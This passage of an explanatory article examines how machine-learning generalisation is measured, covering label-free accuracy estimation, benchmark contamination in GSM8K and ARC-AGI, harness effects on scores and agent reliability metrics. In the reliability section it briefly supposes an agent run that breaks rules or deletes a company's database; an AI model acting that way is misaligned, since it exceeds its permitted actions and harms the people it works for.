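Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but not for hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive. A few extreme models probably account for much of the −0.62 correlation there.

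Wrong labels are harder to rule out as part of the explanation. In a yes-or-no task, a mislabelled X-ray counts against a model that recognises the true answer, while a model that guesses still gets credit half the time. Enough mislabelled X-rays would produce a negative correlation, and new models would show it too. The researchers reply that the correlation is near zero for the most frequently misclassified X-rays. That holds for small subsets, where almost every model gets every X-ray wrong, but for the hardest 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44.

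The subset sizes are also easy to misread. In the example with models A and B, B beats A on only 80 of the 820 images, and they do equally well on most of the others. A subset of 55,000 X-rays does not mean that better models do worse on 55,000 patients. Still, the controls are good enough to undermine the claim that a rising line means shortcuts are rare. A developer who knows which patients belong to which group should plot the line for each group separately.

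### Estimating accuracy without labels

New settings usually supply plenty of inputs long before anyone has labelled them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from these inputs alone.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, or ATC. It uses the confidence a classifier attaches to each answer. Suppose a model classifies ten labelled cases from the old setting with these confidences and gets eight right:

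0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58

The developer picks a threshold that leaves eight of the ten cases above it, such as 0.70, so that the share above the threshold equals the accuracy. It does not matter whether those eight are the ones the model got right. The model then processes ten unlabelled cases from the new setting:

0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55

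Seven of the ten cases have confidence above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. A simpler method uses the average confidence as the estimate, which here is 78%. Another subtracts the six-point fall in average confidence (84% to 78%) from the old accuracy of 80%, which gives 74%. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate by up to eight percentage points for the same inputs. Real estimates use thousands of cases.

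Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracies. The table gives the average error in percentage points, after they adjusted confidence to bring it closer to the success rate on old data. The ATC figures are for the version that scores confidence by how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, images from new sources | 6.0 | 0.8 |
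| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the categories are the same as in training, but the new images show subtypes that were not in the training data, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. ATC is still the better method there, but its estimates are wrong by 18 points on average, so they are of little use for deciding whether to deploy a model.

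Baek and colleagues use agreement between models to predict accuracy on new data. Two models agree on a case if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. The researchers plot agreement on new data against agreement on old data for many pairs of networks, using the probit scale. When the networks' accuracies on new and old data lie on a line, the agreements do too, and the two lines are nearly the same. A developer can therefore fit the agreement line without labels and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data.

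For the rebuilt ImageNet test, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For ResNet-152, it predicts 0.972 × 0.782 − 0.274 = 0.486, which converts to an accuracy of 68.7%, 1.7 points above the measured 67.0%. Baek and colleagues report average errors of no more than 2 points on datasets where the agreement line holds.

The method also shows when it is likely to fail. On Camelyon17, R² was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, so a developer could have seen from unlabelled images that the forecast was unreliable. ATC has no such check. But measuring agreement requires several neural networks, and a buyer often has only one model. Nobody has fully explained why the lines match, and they don't match for other types of model, such as random forests.

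### A broader test of the forecasts

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the data they test it on. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the correlation between the models' rankings by predicted and by actual performance. They counted a method as effective if this correlation was above 0.7. This test is easier than the one Garg and colleagues used, because a method can pass it and still get every model's accuracy wrong by 20 points.

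| New data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, digitally corrupted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Women with illness on chest X-ray (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

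Most methods for predicting performance work on digital corruptions such as blur, which were also the most common test in earlier papers. Their results vary much more on real changes in conditions. At the new hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset, ranking models by agreement tended to place worse models above better ones.

The failures are worst for subgroups in which a spurious correlation misleads the models. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, most blond people in the training data are women. Ordinary training produces classifiers that label blond men as not blond, often with high confidence. Suppose a classifier's confidence is above ATC's threshold for 90 of 100 blond men, but it labels only 40 of them correctly. ATC's estimate of accuracy is then 90%, while the true accuracy is 40%. Networks that learned the same spurious correlation also agree with one another when they are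 wrong, so high agreement between them doesn't show that they are accurate.

Small samples add noise to these results. The CelebA test uses 180 photographs and 30 models, and the margin of error for one model's accuracy is up to about 7 percentage points. Noise can explain a correlation near zero, but it is not a plausible explanation for the −0.92 of another method, which compares the mix of predicted answers on new data with the mix of true answers on old data.

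Yu and colleagues checked whether small groups are difficult in general by running five of the methods separately on each of the seven object categories in PACS, where no strong spurious correlation defines the groups. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their view that spurious correlations cause the failures, although PACS differs from the subgroup datasets in other ways.

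Garg and colleagues had proved that ATC works for one kind of spurious correlation. Their proof covers a simple classifier like the one for cows and camels, with one reliable feature and one misleading one. As the misleading feature's link to the class weakens, ATC's estimate matches the fall in accuracy exactly. But the proof assumes that the reliable feature keeps the same distribution. If that feature's values shrink towards the boundary between the classes, the estimate becomes too high. Real faces or X-rays may not meet this assumption.

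### Why no method can work for every shift

Better methods may reduce these errors, but none can remove them for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues proved that labelled data from the old conditions and unlabelled inputs from the new ones determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy under the new conditions only if further assumptions allow only one possible P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input.

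The medical test that detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones gives 260 positive results at the old hospital, where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill. At a new hospital, 116 of 1,000 patients test positive, and nobody yet knows who is ill. There are at least two possible explanations for the drop. Illness may have become rarer while the test remains as accurate as before on ill people and on healthy people (label shift). Or positive results may have become rarer while patients with a given result are as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift).

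| Per 1,000 patients at the new hospital | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 116 | 116 |
| Patients who are ill | 20 | 104 |
| Positive tests that are correct | 18 | 80 |
| Accuracy of the test | 90% | 94% |

The unlabelled records are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only them must give the same estimate for both. The true accuracy is 94% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one case. The gap in accuracy is modest, but the share of positive results that are correct is 69% under covariate shift and 16% under label shift, which would matter a great deal to the doctors.

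Labelling a few records would help distinguish label shift from covariate shift, which collecting more unlabelled records would not do. If doctors followed up 20 of the patients who tested positive, they would expect about 3 to be ill under label shift and about 14 under covariate shift. Knowing the cause of the change would also help. For instance, label shift is the more natural assumption if the new hospital screens healthy volunteers.

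### Do specialised training methods help?

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of performance instead of predicting it. Many specialised methods train a model on data from several settings, such as different hospitals, and are designed to make it rely only on what those settings have in common. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found such methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training on realistic tasks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, DomainBed, is now a standard test for these methods. Their finding agrees with the WILDS results, where specialised methods mostly failed to help.

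A specialised method can look better than it is if its developers use labels from the target setting to choose between versions. In WILDS, accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs. If these accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs of the same method will score about 12 points above the average. Developers can identify that run only with labelled images from the new hospital, which a real buyer would not yet have. For a fair comparison, developers must therefore choose versions without target labels, for example by their scores on held-back cases from the training hospitals, and give ordinary training the same amount of tuning.

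Galstyan and colleagues also examined why the specialised methods fail. A neural network turns an image into a list of features, which its last layer uses to choose an answer. Suppose a network has a 30% error rate at a new hospital. If refitting only the last layer with that hospital's labels lowers the error to 10%, the features were good but the last layer used them badly. If the error stays near 30%, the features are inadequate.

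The main cause varied with the method, the dataset and even the length of training. On a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours, most methods made the features similar across the training settings but not in the new one. On Camelyon17, making the features more similar across hospitals made them less useful at unseen ones. Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows for this drawback of alignment.

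### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

A system can also check each input and, if it looks unfamiliar, decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Garg and colleagues mention several ways to detect such inputs. The simplest flags a case if the model's confidence is below a threshold. Others measure the uncertainty of a group of models, or estimate how likely the input would be under the training distribution.

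Flagging unfamiliar inputs for human review works well if the model's errors are concentrated in those inputs. Suppose 900 of a hospital's 1,000 patients resemble those in the training data and 100 do not, for example because they are children. The model makes errors on 5% of the familiar patients and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, or 85 patients in total. A detector that flags 80% of the unfamiliar patients and, by mistake, 5% of the familiar ones sends 125 patients to a doctor. The model makes about 51 errors on the remaining 875, so its error rate falls from 8.5% to 5.8%.

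Referrals take up the doctor's time, and how much depends on the share of unfamiliar patients in the new setting. If half the patients were unfamiliar, the same detector would refer 425 of 1,000. Some of those referrals may be unnecessary, because unusual inputs are not always difficult. For example, a model that has learned the shape of a cow can recognise one on a beach.

Detection misses errors on inputs that look ordinary. For example, a confidence threshold lets through confident but wrong answers about the blond men in CelebA. Measuring distance from the training data does not solve this either. Salaudeen and colleagues used CLIP, a large image-and-text model, to select the new images furthest from the training images. The models with better test scores often still did better on these images, and the method did not find the cases on which they did worse.

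The right answers can change even when the inputs do not. Suppose the hospital adopts a new definition of deterioration, so that the model is wrong about 85 of 1,000 patients whose data all resemble the training data. The detector still flags 5% of them, or 50 patients, but its flags are unrelated to which patients the new definition affects. It would catch about 4 of the 85 errors, and the error rate among the remaining 950 patients would still be 8.5%.

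## How is generalisation tested when a model has seen most public data?

Researchers who test a tumour classifier at a new hospital know which hospitals supplied its training data, but outsiders who test a commercial language model usually don't know what it was trained on. Developers collect text from much of the internet and rarely disclose their sources, so a question that looks new to a tester may have been in the training data, word for word or with small changes.

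When a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, the benchmark partly tests recall rather than generalisation. Suppose a fifth of the questions were in the training data, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the others. Its overall score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%, and a tester who does not know which questions leaked cannot work out the 60% from it.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a common precaution, which is to find and delete training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark. Only the developer can run this search, and it misses paraphrases. For example, one problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends two friends a three-page letter twice a week. A web page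 about Maria, who posts three pages to each of her two cousins every Monday and Thursday, could contain the same problem in different words.

Outsiders have four main ways around the problem, and each depends on something they cannot fully check.

| Test | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Newly written questions | They are as hard as the old ones and cover the same material |
| Altered versions of old questions | The change does not make them harder, and the training data lack similar alterations |
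| Questions dated after training | The stated cutoff date covers all the training, and the questions are not close copies of older ones |
| Private questions | Nobody leaks them, and developers cannot produce near-copies from the public examples |

### New questions of the same kind

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built a new test set called GSM1k to mirror GSM8K, roughly as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They paid people to write 2,108 new problems without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further audit, they kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

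The rebuilt ImageNet test showed that a small difference in difficulty can look like overfitting, so the team compared the difficulty of the old and new problems. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. That sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but it gives no sign that the new problems are harder.

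The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between two tests of this size is about 3 points. Chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points, but it does not explain a drop of 8. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

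The researchers also looked for signs of memorisation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability that the model would produce it. Models tend to give a higher probability to text from their training data. Those that gave GSM8K's test questions a higher probability generally had larger drops in score on GSM1k, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but most of the variation between models has other causes. A high probability also doesn't show whether a model was trained on the questions themselves or on many imitations of them.

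The strongest models may have lost so little because their developers removed test questions more carefully, or because the models had learned arithmetic well enough that leaked questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for just one of its models. This inference is reasonable but rests on a single model. Contaminated models could also do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

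A test like this is also useful only for a limited time, because once its questions are public, they can enter the training data of later models. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest.

### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered existing questions instead of commissioning new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to produce 5,000 questions. Other versions added either two clauses that made the problem longer or one clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

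| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names and numbers made little difference to most of these models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the drop statistically significant for nearly all 25 models, but their test treats each model's original score as exact, even though it comes from only 100 questions. With that few questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of almost 7 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drop is not significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues.

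Longer problems are harder for anyone. Solving one template means finding the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs less per minute after the first ten minutes, which takes about four steps. Adding a second price change and a discount raises that to about eight. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 81% to 66%. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell much more than that, while o1-preview's did not clearly fall.

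The irrelevant clause had the greatest effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models reproduce solution steps from their training data, where such clauses usually call for subtraction. That is plausible, but school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a person might also assume that each one matters. Scores from schoolchildren on the same questions would help to settle this.

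The best models in the study date from 2024, so these figures are out of date. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested newer but small models with a more drastic change. They rewrote competition mathematics problems, replacing a familiar rule with a false one, such as a different order of operations, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the stated rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter version. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty questions explain only a little of the loss. The models still followed the new rule in more than a third of cases, which recall of the usual rule cannot explain.

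### Questions from after the cutoff

A question that first appeared after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. But new questions may be harder or easier than old ones, so a comparison needs a control. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems published before its training cutoff and 60% of those published after it. An older model, trained before any of the problems appeared, solves 50% of the earlier problems and 45% of the later ones. If the later problems are harder by the same amount for both models, difficulty accounts for 5 points of the newer model's 20-point drop, and contamination may account for the other 15.

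A question's date also doesn't show how much it differs from the training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. However, the game is a sequel, and players had written about its predecessor for years. The result is good evidence that the model can play an unfamiliar instalment of a series, but weaker evidence that it can play an entirely unfamiliar game.

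### Choosing the training data

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model has seen by training it themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) to study chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Their models worked on short strings of letters, using two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each task, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

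Models got the whole output correct 100% of the time on pairs of operations from the training data. When the researchers trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, the whole output was correct 0.01% of the time. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

In another version, the researchers trained a model on the two operations in one order and tested it on the other. The model always gave the right answer but wrote the wrong steps. The order does not affect the answer: changing the letters first turns APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN, while moving the first letter to the end first turns it into PPLEA and then CCYRN. The model had evidently written the steps in the order it was trained on. A test that marked only the answers would have recorded perfect generalisation.

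These models are tiny by commercial standards, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, but Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger public models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Those results do less to address the limited variety of the training data. Training on three pairs of operations does little to make a model learn operations as parts that it can combine freely, whereas the data for a large language model contain a huge number of combinations. The experiment shows that chains of thought can be imitation, but not that they always are.

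Another result makes the findings harder to apply to large models. The models quickly learned the new pair of operations when it made up just 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. If so little data is enough, a large model may succeed on a seemingly new task because its training data included a few similar examples that outsiders could not find.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let B be the largest possible loss on one case and Δ the total variation distance between training and test data, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With high probability, the theorem says,

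test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with both failure and perfect success on a new combination, and the evidence for failure comes only from the experiments.

Chen and colleagues tested whether specialised training helps with tasks less similar to the training problems. From 44,785 problems, they took the 2,000 nearest the centre of one cluster of similar problems and trained two models on them, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They tested the models on five sets of problems at increasing distances from that centre. The table gives each model's change in accuracy from before this training, in percentage points.

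| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that such training can harm performance on distant problems. But each test set has only 80 problems, so the losses in the last column amount to three problems for one model and two for the other. The steady decline in both models is more convincing than the reversal at the end.

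Researchers compared training on a benchmark's training questions with training on the test questions themselves. With reinforcement learning, training on the test questions gave almost none of the expected advantage. The larger model's GSM8K score rose from 88.4% to 91.7% after training on the training questions and to 91.9% after training on the test questions. This suggests that the two sets of questions are so alike that keeping the test questions unseen makes little difference. A private test set that closely resembles the public questions has the same weakness.

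### Puzzles with private answers

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to make memorisation useless. The first set appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which uses only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Official scores come from private puzzles.

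ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle in the first set and 300 seconds on one in the second. More than 400 untrained people took part in tests to confirm that every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solvable.

The best ARC-AGI-2 score was about 3% in May 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in its own table.

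The foundation questions whether this rise shows that models can adapt to new rules. Its paper describes how a developer could produce the same rise without that ability. A model generates puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of training puzzles, and most private puzzles would then be similar to at least one of them, even if no private puzzle had leaked.

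The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt to Google's Gemini 3 included neither the benchmark's name nor the colour key. The model's written reasoning still correctly labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is strong evidence that the training set included ARC data, but only weak evidence of training on millions of artificial puzzles, because the public puzzles and their colour key have been online since 2019.

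### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games. The player receives no instructions and must work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The foundation also keeps a larger share of the test private. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. Of these, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are for a competition.

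The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person on a level gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the person on each, gets 25% for each level and 0.25 × 6/15 = 10% for the game. A model that completes all five with 26% more actions than the person on each gets about 63%, so the score is not the share of games solved.

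The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed it, so the 100% figure doesn't describe how an average person performs. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported 0.25%, measured against the second-best of ten human players. ARC Prize later switched to a middling player among those who succeeded, which probably explains most of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, less than six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.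 No higher score under the same conditions seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

### What the harness adds

On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same games. The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory during a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The table shows Astra's scores at four reasoning settings.

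| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's standard-harness score of 62.7%.

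OpenAI had already found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the company's explanation.

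The result also casts doubt on the foundation's claim that the format of the test was not holding models back. In its paper, the foundation cited as clear evidence a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with strategies for a few public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. However, the way the test handled memory clearly held back at least GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the very low early scores may reflect lost memory as well as an inability to learn new games.

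The Duke harness supplied knowledge of particular games, so a high score partly reflected what its designers knew. The Provider Adapter supplies memory, which human players also have, but no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet similarly accepts general settings available to every customer but not software made for the benchmark.

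The standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. The 99.9% score is more relevant to a buyer who will run Astra with OpenAI's memory features, because those features are part of the operating conditions. That buyer should not expect the same performance from Astra inside other software.

### Two explanations for the rise

On one reading, models can now learn tasks that are really new. The private games are unpublished, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the release, ARC Prize expected models to still need far more actions than people even when they solved a game, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

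ARC Prize also reports that Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used the notation to plan its moves. This looks like reasoning about a new problem, but a model trained on thousands of similar games might write similar notes.

The other possible explanation is that developers trained their models on games like these. The format was already public by then. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates a preview to July 2025, and the full release followed in March 2026. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain and that targeted training is a plausible cause.

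The best evidence for this second reading comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of similar puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as the rival model Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although the Fable models had reached only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game with common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that type of game, though Witness results cannot show what Anthropic used for training. A single game is weak evidence, and these results concern Opus 5, not Astra.

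The two readings are partly compatible. People who have played many video games also learn new ones faster, and this is not considered cheating. The scores are good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this general type, but much weaker evidence about its ability to do very different tasks. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

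A better test would vary how much new tasks differ from known ones while keeping them equally hard for people. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes controlled variations of ARC tasks to examine whether a model transfers what it has worked out. Suppose people score 50% on new games, whether the mechanics are familiar or unfamiliar. A model that scores 90% on the familiar kind and 85% on the unfamiliar kind has probably learned how to learn such games. If it scores 90% and 30%, it more likely did well on the familiar kind because it had practised on similar games.

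Developers could get a clearer answer by retraining a model without any game-like tasks, as Sun and colleagues did when they left strong cyclones out of the training data, but this would be very expensive for a large model. It would be cheaper to rerun older models, whose training ended before the preview of July 2025, in a harness that preserves their reasoning. If they also improve greatly, training on games similar to ARC-AGI-3 cannot be the reason. If they stay near zero, the newer models' gains came from something in later training, which could be either better general reasoning or practice on similar games.

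## Does a system that succeeds once succeed every time?

Two agents with the same score can behave very differently when they repeat a task. (An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a database, over several steps.) For example, two agents might each succeed in 60% of their runs on ten tasks, but one always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four, while the other solves each task in 60% of its attempts.

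| | Fixed agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five runs | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding in all k runs is p^k, which they call pass^k. For the erratic agent, with p = 0.6 and k = 5, pass@k is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99% and pass^k is 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks.

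Pass@k is the relevant figure when someone can recognise a good result. A programmer with thorough tests can run the erratic agent five times and keep a version that passes. An airline can't issue five refunds and then choose the correct one, so it should care about pass^k. The fixed agent is also easier to manage, because its users can learn which four tasks not to give it.

### Four dimensions

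Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their definition is broader than the engineering one because it includes how well an agent judges its own work, but narrower because it doesn't specify a period of operation.

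Outcome consistency, one of the three parts of consistency, uses the formula above with the observed share of successful runs in place of p. An agent that always fails scores 1, just like one that always succeeds, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

Trajectory consistency compares the actions in different runs. One run might look up a booking, check the customer's identity and issue a refund, while another checks the identity first. The runs get full marks for the mix of actions because they contain the same kinds, but only 0.33 for order, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits. Resource consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the cost, time or number of calls divided by its mean. If a task costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score is 0.61.

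Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes were tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

Predictability also has three measures, including calibration and discrimination. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate across groups of runs with similar stated confidence. Discrimination is the AUC of the stated confidence, which is how often a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a failed one. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which results to check.

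The Brier score combines the two. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the version used here is

1 − average of (c − y)²

The agent that always states 70% confidence scores 0.79. An equally successful agent that states 95% confidence when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs that break a rule and the average severity of the violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, but their safety score is also an average. An agent gets 0.99 whether two runs in 100 break a rule with medium severity or one run in 100 deletes a company's database.

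### How the researchers tested 15 models

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover GPT-6 Astra. Each model worked on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks for a general assistant involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, customer service agents talk to a simulated customer and change bookings or issue refunds in a database.

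τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. When they compared the results with those for all 50 tasks, removing the faulty ones had improved accuracy, and it had improved predictability and safety for almost every agent. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense, since an agent that gives the right answer every time fails such a task every time.

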